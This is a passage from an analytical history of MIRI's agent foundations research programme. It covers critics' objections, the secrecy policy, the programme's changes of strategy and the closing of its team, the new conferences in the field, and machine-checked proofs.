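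| Deconfusion | Clearer thinking about minds and agency, which alignment requires | Other research also reduces confusion, and rough ideas may not carry over to real systems |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build an AI system that people understand | Good reasoning may be too messy for such a theory, or the theory may be too costly to use |
| Prediction | A theory exact enough to tell roughly how any AI system will behave | The objections to precise specification apply here too |

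Precise specification and prediction are easy to confuse. Precise specification requires only that people can build at least one advanced system they understand, whereas prediction requires a theory that works for every system, including one that somebody else trained by methods nobody understands.

Several MIRI researchers made the deconfusion argument. Demski also expected that people would eventually be able to build agents from the ground up. Rice and Manheim named only one person who was explicitly working towards prediction, John Wentworth, a researcher outside MIRI. Wei Dai made the modest argument from incidental utility. He had worked on decision theory and had given the danger of speeding up AI as a reason for stopping.

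Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that MIRI's deconfusion research was too many steps removed from the advanced systems that people would eventually build. Researchers would have to use a theory of rationality to understand machine learning, then use that understanding to draw conclusions about those systems. Shah thought an exact theory, like those in physics, could support several such steps, but expected MIRI's theories to remain too rough to support more than one.

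Dewey's criticisms are mostly about exact theories, whereas Soares defended the research as a way to become less confused, so both could be right. AIXI's failure to help engineers is good evidence against a plan to build AI systems from axioms, but much weaker evidence against studying AIXI to find out what a better theory would need.

Ngo later admitted that on a couple of occasions he had criticised HRAD and then realised that people working on it did not depend on the belief he was attacking. He explained that without a clearly stated position, a critic has to work out what the position is before rebutting it. His complaint was about MIRI's reasons for wanting its theorems, not the difficulty of the proofs. MIRI had published the theorems in full but had left some of those reasons unclear, so critics had to guess.

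Rice and Manheim also wrote that no related academic discipline had embraced or fully evaluated the research. They attributed this to its goals, which were aimed at potential problems with AI and therefore cut across several fields.

### Christiano's approach was easier to criticise

One commenter under Dewey's essay suspected that Christiano's approach looked better than MIRI's only because fewer people had examined it. The commenter estimated that people had discussed MIRI's approach online at least ten times as much. Some people at MIRI had apparently looked into Christiano's ideas without writing down their criticisms. Christiano also seemed to be the only person working on the approach, so he was the only one who could answer objections.

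Christiano agreed with the basic point but thought it was outweighed by the fact that he was writing pseudocode and actual code, which people could criticise usefully. He expected many of the problems they found to affect MIRI's approach too. Logical inductors, for example, can fail in unfamiliar situations for much the same reasons as machine-learning systems. He had also offered definitions of what it would mean for people to think their values through, and critics had publicly disputed them. Christiano thought Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster had escaped such criticism because it was too vague.

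Dewey said he had found it much harder to understand anything beyond the basic argument for HRAD than to understand why Christiano thought his own approach was promising. Another commenter had followed MIRI since 2011 and still felt they understood Christiano's approach better, despite spending more time on MIRI's. The first commenter was not convinced, because Christiano's approach had to produce systems that could compete with unsafe ones, and his argument might become just as hard to follow once he explained how.

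MIRI stated individual results exactly but did not explain as clearly how they would lead to a safe AI system. A critic who wanted to know whether the plan would work needed that explanation, and so could call the work less concrete despite its formal proofs. Even ten times as much discussion could still leave open whether the plan would work.

### Why people do not "get" agent foundations

In August 2025 Alex Altair, a researcher in agent foundations, tried to explain why the field puzzled outsiders. *Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025) described it as neither quite mathematics, which can study any consistent set of axioms, nor quite science, which looks for theories that fit observations. Altair wanted to understand agents, which exist in the real world, but his methods were almost entirely mathematical, and he did not yet know which mathematical objects were the right ones.

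People often asked one agent foundations researcher what experiments he planned to run. He found the question as odd as being asked why he had not soldered together a prototype. He spent his time reading mathematics books, pacing around and trying to prove theorems. He wrote that powerful agents did not exist yet and that current AI models did not display what he was trying to understand. He thought he already had enough information about agents from decades of ordinary life and many conversations with other researchers, but he did not yet understand it.

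Altair compared the field to the theory of computation. Once people had a good definition of computation, they could work out a great deal without building anything. For example, they invented general-purpose programming languages before they had machines to run them, and developed much of the theory of quantum computing before quantum computers existed.

An anonymous outsider to AI safety replied to the essay that experiments show whether a mathematical framework describes anything real. In the critic's view, countless theories are as simple and elegant as the ones that fit the world, yet fit nothing. People remember the pure mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the far larger amount that never did. They also tend to take their examples from physics, where simple laws work unusually well. Computation might be another such field.

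The critic also argued that Altair did have something to test. Humans are intelligent and behave like agents in some ways but not in others, and AI models are cheap to experiment on. A theory that applied to neither would be unlikely to apply to the first dangerous AI systems. Even a correct theorem can be useless in practice, because an algorithm that is fast in theory may have so much fixed overhead that nobody can run it. The cooperation theorem is open to the same doubt because the threshold for FairBots with limited budgets is missing.

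The critic worried that mathematics is appealing and makes an argument seem more certain than is justified until somebody shows that the model fits the problem. None of this suggests that the critic found the mathematics too hard.

Another reader listed ideas that had come largely from thought, including Turing machines, information theory and Einstein's work on simultaneity, and added that most experiments also lead nowhere. The critic answered that scientists had kept the successful theories because they later checked them against observations. Altair had written that Turing was trying to understand computation so that people could build better computers. Two other readers doubted this because they remembered Turing's work as answering a question in pure mathematics. Altair said he was not very confident on the point.

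Altair also said that the critic had read too much into his remarks about experiments. He said he constantly worried about whether his assumptions matched reality, and that he meant to apply any theory that made strong claims. After a little over three years of work, he did not yet have such a theory, and he would not be surprised if it took a few more years. Without one, even an outsider who knows a lot of mathematics has very little to assess.

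In the same discussion, Ngo wrote that he had changed his position dramatically. He now basically endorsed a view very close to the one he had criticised in 2018, and thought people should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics.

Another critic complained that the field made no testable predictions about current or near-future systems. Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of learning, offered a partial counterexample. He had predicted that language models would do reasonably well, without extra training, at a prediction task based on Solomonoff's theory, and they apparently did. Dewey had asked for this kind of connection to current systems in 2017, although Wyeth's result does not yet explain or fix a failure in one. Wyeth called the connection very loose and said he was working on a better example.

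## Withheld research, changes of strategy and the closing of the team

MIRI changed direction several times between 2016 and 2024, and it ended up without an agent foundations team. If mathematical opacity caused a particular change, there should be some sign that MIRI was reacting to people who could not follow the mathematics. The sign to look for depends on the change:

| Change | What would suggest that opacity was at work |
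|---|---|
| 2016: a machine-learning agenda | MIRI picked the new problems so that more researchers could follow them |
| 2017: engineering-heavy research | MIRI could not find enough people with the right mathematics |
| 2018: keeping most results private | MIRI saw little point in publishing because readers did not understand its papers |
| 2020: giving up on the 2017 research | The work lacked money, staff or criticism because outsiders could not follow it |
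| 2024: policy and communications first | MIRI wanted a case that people could follow without mathematics |
| June 2024: the end of the team | The people who closed the team could not judge its research |

### Machine learning and engineering

MIRI (2016) said it adopted its machine-learning agenda mainly because recent progress in deep learning suggested that fairly simple methods inspired by neural networks could be powerful and general. The agent foundations agenda had made no assumption about what advanced AI would look like, but half of the researchers would now ask what to do if advanced AI resembled the machine learning of the time.

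Most of the eight problems are easy to state. Suppose a program learns to recognise tanks from photographs in which every tank is under a cloudy sky and every scene without a tank is sunny. The photographs don't determine whether it should detect tanks or clouds. MIRI wanted a general method for such a program to detect the ambiguity and ask a person how to classify a tank in sunshine. Another problem was how to stop a system that is building a house for a homeless family from knocking down the neighbours' houses, without anyone listing every kind of damage in advance.

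MIRI added that this research was more obviously connected to mainstream AI than its recent work on logical uncertainty and game theory, and so would make it easier to collaborate with AI researchers. This is the closest MIRI came to saying that its trouble reaching outsiders affected what it worked on, though the trouble it meant was the distance between its topics and theirs. The proofs in the new agenda could be just as hard because MIRI wanted, for example, realistic statistical limits on how often the tank program would go wrong.

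That August, MIRI (2016) also ranked stronger ties to the research community third among its priorities, after technical progress and a larger team. Outside opinion may still have had some influence. MIRI thanked Olah, Amodei and Steinhardt for discussing the new agenda, and all three were among the advisers who assessed MIRI's work in logic for Open Philanthropy that year.

MIRI (2017) attributed the next change to a new view of the "strategic landscape". Since 2015 it had wanted to run several research programmes at the same time once it could support a larger team. It continued with agent foundations alongside the new work, which Soares described a year later without technical details. Most machine learning relies on gradient descent, which gradually adjusts a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. The resulting systems are hard for people to interpret. MIRI was looking for a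 different basis for powerful AI that people could understand and direct from the start. Its researchers wrote software to test their intuitions, much of it in the programming language Haskell.

This change is the best evidence that mathematics had limited who could do the work. Soares believed that good engineers from many backgrounds could now contribute, after years when MIRI had depended on an unusual kind of mathematician. By the end of 2019, MIRI had added eight research staff in two years, close to its goal of ten, and it expected to have 20 early in 2020. It had hired only four research fellows in 2015, although it also had much less money then.

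However, Fallenstein had started a forerunner of the new research about three years earlier, so easier hiring was not its origin. Soares said that MIRI kept going because the ideas were opening up new lines of inquiry. He did not expect outsiders to find the new research easier to judge. He guessed that most would see no practical interest in it, and that anyone unexcited by logical induction would probably be unexcited by this too. For the time being, the evidence of progress would be mostly abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations.

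### Keeping results private

In November 2018, Soares announced a policy of keeping most results inside MIRI unless somebody explicitly decided to release them. MIRI had been cautious before. Anna Salamon, a board member, recalled that it had tried "paranoidly" to make sure logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it, even though the method involved no practical engineering.

Soares used two comparisons to explain the danger. In interval arithmetic, a computer keeps a lower and an upper limit for every number, which show how large the rounding error could be. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and its discoverer could safely tell everyone about it. People used probability theory, which cannot recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, to develop the machine learning that can. A theory of how to build safe AI might resemble either one, and Soares thought it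 was very difficult to tell in advance which.

The worry also affected how people at MIRI thought. Researchers noticed that they were shying away from ideas that might speed up AI. They reported that they could think more freely at MIRI's closed retreats, where everybody knew that nothing would be shared outside.

Soares's other main argument was that early results are not worth the effort of explaining. Michael Faraday recorded his discoveries about electricity and magnetism in hundreds of pages of laboratory notes, and James Clerk Maxwell later condensed them into a few equations. Most scientists could wait for Maxwell's equations, and Soares considered MIRI's current work to be at the stage of Faraday's notes.

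Opacity probably did contribute to this decision. Soares often met people who had read some of MIRI's papers and deeply misunderstood why it had written them. Most people in the field "look at us kind of funny", he wrote, when MIRI said it was excited about logical induction. He concluded that they had not been getting much out of its publications anyway. He was describing confusion about MIRI's motives, and did not say that readers had trouble with the proofs. He admitted that he and other senior staff had never been especially good at explaining what they were doing and why. Because MIRI had failed to get its reasons across, it seemed to have little to lose by keeping its research secret, but secrecy gave outsiders even less chance to learn those reasons.

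Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess recruits, would get less useful criticism, and would be harder for donors to evaluate. He said MIRI had not adopted it years earlier because of these drawbacks, and could do so now partly because money was less scarce.

#### How secrecy differs from difficult mathematics

When a proof is hard, a funder can find a better reader, allow more time or ask for a version that a computer can check, but none of these helps if the funder is not allowed to see the result. Soares, for example, mentioned that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem, and added in a footnote that a paper would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually." People had been arguing about that problem for five years, but until the paper appeared, even the best logicians among them could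 not check whether he had solved it.

Secrecy also made MIRI's published work a poor guide to its unpublished research. In *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), MIRI warned that its public research was "unrepresentative of our research as a whole". Even a donor who understood every paper would have known little about what most of the money funded.

Withholding the research also hid its failures. In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress on the new research, but also disappointment at the lack of concrete results. A year later Soares said the project had largely failed. Outsiders had not seen the work, so they could not judge it for themselves in the meantime. If MIRI had published it, even in very difficult papers, at least a few specialists could have noticed that something was wrong.

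Soares predicted that the policy would speed up research on balance. But Demski, who spent years under it, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that secret research lacks the feedback that public research gets, and that this seemed to slow it down significantly. He also wrote that the secrecy had left him feeling somewhat burned out, and that he had never been clear about what was supposed to happen if MIRI discovered something good enough. Neither man offered any measurement of the policy's effect on the pace of research.

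A MIRI employee said in late 2025 that people slightly overestimate how much MIRI withheld for fear of speeding up AI. The employee also said that this fear was not why MIRI had published no full list of its outputs and budgets.

### The failure of the 2017 research

By December 2020 neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the new research to keep it as his main focus. Soares did not know whether to blame the way MIRI had carried it out, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. He still had some hope for the theory, but he thought the work was moving too slowly given how soon advanced AI might arrive. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project and others moved on to different experiments.

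Outsiders' trouble with mathematics can hardly have caused this, because they had not seen the mathematics. MIRI also had plenty of money. Besides Open Philanthropy's grant, it received $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from other donors in 2020. A further $563,000 was on the way from the fund, and MIRI decided not to hold a winter fundraiser.

Secrecy is a better candidate, because an outside critic might have found any flaw in the theory sooner. This is only a possibility, since MIRI has not described the theory in enough detail for anyone to look for a flaw now. The employee quoted above remembered a research push of 2020 and 2021 as an ambitious project with many people working on one speculative idea. The employee concluded from MIRI's record that a project needs an owner with a clear vision, and that smaller and clearer projects succeed more often.

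MIRI continued its agent foundations research after the 2020 announcement, though some readers thought it was abandoning the work. Garrabrant had just published a theory called Cartesian frames, which describes an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings, and MIRI named it among the most interesting public work of the year.

### Policy, communications and the end of the team

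MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, then changed its strategy in 2023 and announced the change in January 2024. Harlan Stewart, who revived MIRI's newsletter, explained that MIRI had become more pessimistic about solving the alignment problem in time and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop frontier AI development.

Events in 2023 affected both judgements. The language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some people at MIRI had expected. In a poll that autumn, the median estimate among its researchers was nine years until AI matched people in general. The public had also reacted better than MIRI expected. An article in which Yudkowsky called for a worldwide halt was the most viewed page on *Time*'s website for a week. When Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, attended a forum at the US Senate, the majority leader opened it by asking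 everyone for their probability of doom.

MIRI had aimed most of its outreach at people who might do technical work. It was now turning to policymakers and the general public, whom it could not have reached with proofs about formal systems. But growing pessimism about the time left is enough to explain its decision to give up research, and MIRI did not say it was doing so because outsiders found the work hard to follow.

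One staff member dissented in a footnote to the announcement. They thought MIRI would contribute more through research in the longer run, and wanted it to use its experience with agent foundations to develop theory for safety standards. They also thought that technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments, would do more to persuade government advisers and the leaders of AI companies than philosophical arguments for the public.

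The agent foundations team left six months later. Soares and Yudkowsky had set it up and, in MIRI's word, "sponsored" it within the organisation, but both now doubted that such research would produce significant results in time. Senior staff considered giving the team a new focus, or turning it into an independent group that would raise its own money under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided it was better to part ways.

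This change is the hardest to explain by mathematical opacity. Yudkowsky had posed many of the problems, and Soares had taught himself the logic and co-written several of the papers. Few people were better able to read the team's work. Other senior staff may have relied on their opinion because they could not judge the research themselves. If so, nobody else could have defended the team once Yudkowsky and Soares lost hope. There is no published account of whether this happened.

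A lack of money does not seem to have forced the decision either. MIRI (2024) expected to spend $5.6 million that year and was looking to hire more communications specialists and governance researchers in 2025.

In the online discussion of MIRI's newsletter, one reader was surprised that MIRI would not even lend the team its legal umbrella. The reader argued that the point of halting AI development was to gain time, and asked why MIRI would not support people who would use that time. Someone from MIRI answered that its leaders collectively did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular. This person thought it was good that the research existed, and said MIRI still sponsored some other alignment work.

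### What people blamed afterwards

Jessica Taylor, who had led the machine-learning agenda and left MIRI in 2017, wrote after the team closed that agent foundations at MIRI was "unambiguously a failed project". She saw it as part of Yudkowsky's attempt to build a complete theory of good reasoning from ideas such as Bayesian probability and expected utility, precise enough to be programmed. MIRI's open problems were the gaps in that theory. The mathematicians and computer scientists it hired made some progress, notably with logical induction, but did not come close to filling them.

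Taylor left open whether the theory had started from the wrong ideas or MIRI had tried to complete it in the wrong way. She had thought failure likely since about 2017, when secrecy inside MIRI increased. Others, including Wei Dai, had doubted earlier that a small technical team could finish such a philosophical project. None of these explanations depends on outsiders being unable to follow the mathematics.

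One reader replied that the idea of reducing thought to mathematics was far older than MIRI, and that ten years of work by one institute could not refute it. Another thought that roughly ten people had achieved more in about ten years than anyone should have expected. The second reader's view is closer to that of the MIRI employee who called the team a "slam dunk" because its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. The employee's verdict is compatible with Taylor's, because the employee was judging the team's influence and Taylor was judging whether it had finished what it set out to do.

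Another researcher, whose work MIRI had funded, worried more about how MIRI's verdict affected everyone else. When MIRI in effect admitted defeat, many people concluded that any similar approach must fail. MIRI's extreme pessimism also gave them a reason to ignore it, since they were doomed anyway if it was right. The researcher thought MIRI had given too little attention to earlier research, had been poorly organised and had become something of an echo chamber, but had still made important progress.

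If this researcher is right, opacity may have made the damage worse. People who can't assess a theory for themselves have more reason to care whether its founders still believe in it. They may treat the founders' loss of confidence as the best evidence available, just as some donors had treated other donors' support as evidence that MIRI deserved money.

#### Ngo's history of the field

In August 2026 Ngo published the first of five planned essays on the past decade of AI alignment. He had changed sides since comparing intelligence to evolutionary fitness. He dismissed agent foundations for his first five years in AI safety, and took it up about two years before the essay, although he lacked a strong background in mathematics. His case suggests that doubts about the purpose of the research can keep someone away longer than the mathematics does.

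Ngo argued that science advances when people develop new concepts that eventually replace the old way of seeing a subject. Such work is often hard to evaluate while in progress. Universities expect researchers to divide it into papers and defend each one separately, which in his view pushes them towards questions that are easy to settle. His example was reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Until recently, most of the theory dealt with unrealistically simple cases in which the program can list every situation in a table, because these were the easiest to prove things about. He considered agent foundations the only part of alignment research that consistently aimed at conceptual progress.

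If good conceptual work is hard to judge early on, a funder who waits for easy evidence will miss it. But bad conceptual work is hard to judge early on too, so a funder also needs some way to tell the two apart. Ngo suggested looking at MIRI's record. MIRI had seen the risks of advanced AI long before others did, and he thought this showed a deep enough understanding to justify generous funding. Being right about a danger is some evidence of good judgement, but much weaker evidence that a particular programme of theorems will reduce the danger.

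He blamed Open Philanthropy for following prestige instead. In 2017 it gave $3.75 million to MIRI, almost $10 million to groups at universities and $30 million to OpenAI. Ngo objected in particular to Dewey's point that few AI researchers supported MIRI's approach. He described relying on this point as deferring to people who did not yet take the risk seriously. The objection is only partly fair, because Dewey had given special weight to researchers who thought carefully about AI risk, and his biggest piece of evidence was the opinion of advisers he knew well.

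Ngo also mentioned a logic professor who considered Christiano and colleagues' 2013 paper on probabilistic logic groundbreaking enough to belong in every logic textbook. Steinhardt thought MIRI had oversold this work. Both could be right, because a result can be important in logic and have little to do with AI.

Readers disputed much of this history. Dai thought Ngo had criticized MIRI too gently, because around 2013 MIRI had planned to build a self-improving Friendly AI with a small team. As far as he knew, MIRI had not clearly dropped that plan by 2016, so a larger grant would have paid for it. Ngo answered that the plan was safer than it sounds, since its first step was to solve agent foundations, and a team that got stuck on that step would do no harm.

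Slepnev, who first proved that two FairBots cooperate, thought agent foundations had little connection to the AI systems that companies were building. He saw it as "only" an extremely enjoyable field of mathematics and philosophy, and he disliked overselling it.

Another reader argued that theory often has to wait for engineering. Steam engines came more than a century before thermodynamics, and early scientists learned a great deal by measuring the engines. Somebody corrected this history by pointing out that James Watt's improved engine had relied on Joseph Black's research into heat. But Black was closer to an experimenter than to a theorist who works with symbols, so the correction gives little support to agent foundations.

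Several people asked why a deep theory of intelligence would help safety more than it helped people build more powerful AI. Expected utility theory, for instance, arguably gave reinforcement learning its idea of reward. Ngo acknowledged that this was a deep gap in his argument that he had not yet closed. The same problem had led Soares to keep results private eight years earlier.

### Where the research went

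The team's members planned to continue as independent researchers. Some supporters had been privately trying to find them a new home. One had written an open letter against MIRI's decision but never published it, after concluding that the researchers would be better off in an organisation that believed in their work and let them raise their own money. Another expected that some funders who disliked MIRI's politics might now be willing to pay for the research.

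No such home had appeared by the time one of those supporters reported back. The new Agent Foundations Field Network had applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former MIRI researchers but received only a small amount, so it still looked as if they would have to seek money individually. Demski opened an account through which people could pay him directly each month, which he preferred to regularly justifying his work in grant applications. He kept tiling agents as his main subject and set out to make his research more open, partly by letting others listen in on his video calls.

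ALTER (2024), an organisation based in Israel, reported that its American sister project had hired Alexander Appel, one of the two developers of infra-Bayesianism, as MIRI turned away from mathematics.

The subject now has its own conferences as well. Iliad (2024) announced the first ILIAD conference for August 2024 in Berkeley, expecting more than 100 people, with Garrabrant, Kosoy and Wentworth among the speakers. Its 2025 successor, ODYSSEY, had published proceedings, and Iliad linked to the submissions on OpenReview, a website conferences use to handle papers and reviews. Iliad planned for 150 to 200 people in August 2026.

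Besides agent foundations, these events cover topics such as singular learning theory, which uses geometry to study how neural networks learn, and computational mechanics, the study of what a system must keep track of to predict a process. A narrower series deals only with the mathematics of agency. For its third meeting, at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026, Iliad expected about 35 people and listed decision theory and logical induction among the topics. The difference in size suggests that mathematical theory attracts more people when it is about the neural networks that companies use, although the narrower meeting may also have been kept small by design.

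These groups advertise their mathematics. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel described Iliad as an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in AI alignment, and said it would choose people for its 2026 training programmes by their "estimated mathematical strength". MIRI had also looked for mathematical talent, but found that many able mathematicians did not share its sense of which problems mattered. Selecting for mathematical strength alone may bring in more people without resolving that disagreement.

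Gietelink Oldenziel of Iliad thought superintelligence might be less than a year away, and gave this as a reason to bring people into the field as fast as possible. Soares and Yudkowsky had given up on agent foundations because they also thought there was little time. A belief that time is short can support either decision, depending on how quickly someone expects the theory to produce results.

Other new groups want to connect theory to working systems. Matt Dellago announced AIXI Labs, which will study Hutter's ideal agent together with systems that keep learning by trial and error. It plans to strengthen the technical case that superintelligence is dangerous and build prototypes of safety measures based on the theory. Dewey had complained that nobody seemed to have applied AIXI to real systems, so working prototypes would be the kind of evidence he was asking for.

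### Proofs that machines write and check

AI systems can now write long proofs in a form that a computer can check. Duclaux and colleagues used AI agents to write such proofs for their results on FairBot and related programs. A reader who trusts the proof-checking software only has to check the definitions and theorem statements.

A proof assistant would have helped with part of the 2016 review. It would have rejected the faulty step in *Asymptotic Convergence*, and Open Philanthropy would not have needed a specialist to find it. The specialist's other comments would still have been useful, since a proof assistant does not check whether earlier papers cover some of the same ground.

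HOL4 had checked the theorems in the self-reference paper from the same review, yet the advisers still disagreed about how promising the paper was. As proofs become easier to check, more papers will have verified theorems, but funders will still have to decide how valuable those theorems are.

Difficult proofs will also become a less reliable sign of quality now that AI can produce them. The committee of STOC 2027, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has said that AI makes it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Yudkowsky's preference for ideas that take three paragraphs to explain now looks more practical, but someone still has to recognise which of those ideas are right.

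Some supporters of agent foundations see AI as a reason to keep the field going. The unpublished open letter argued that researchers should have problems ready in case there is a period when AI systems can do much of the work but are not yet too dangerous. Demski also wanted to use AI to speed up safety research. This plan requires people who can state the right problems, and MIRI had more trouble finding them than finding people who could prove theorems.

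In a few cases, a proof could help settle whether a result matters. For example, if an AI system found the missing threshold for bounded FairBots and it was modest, the theorem would describe programs that people could run.
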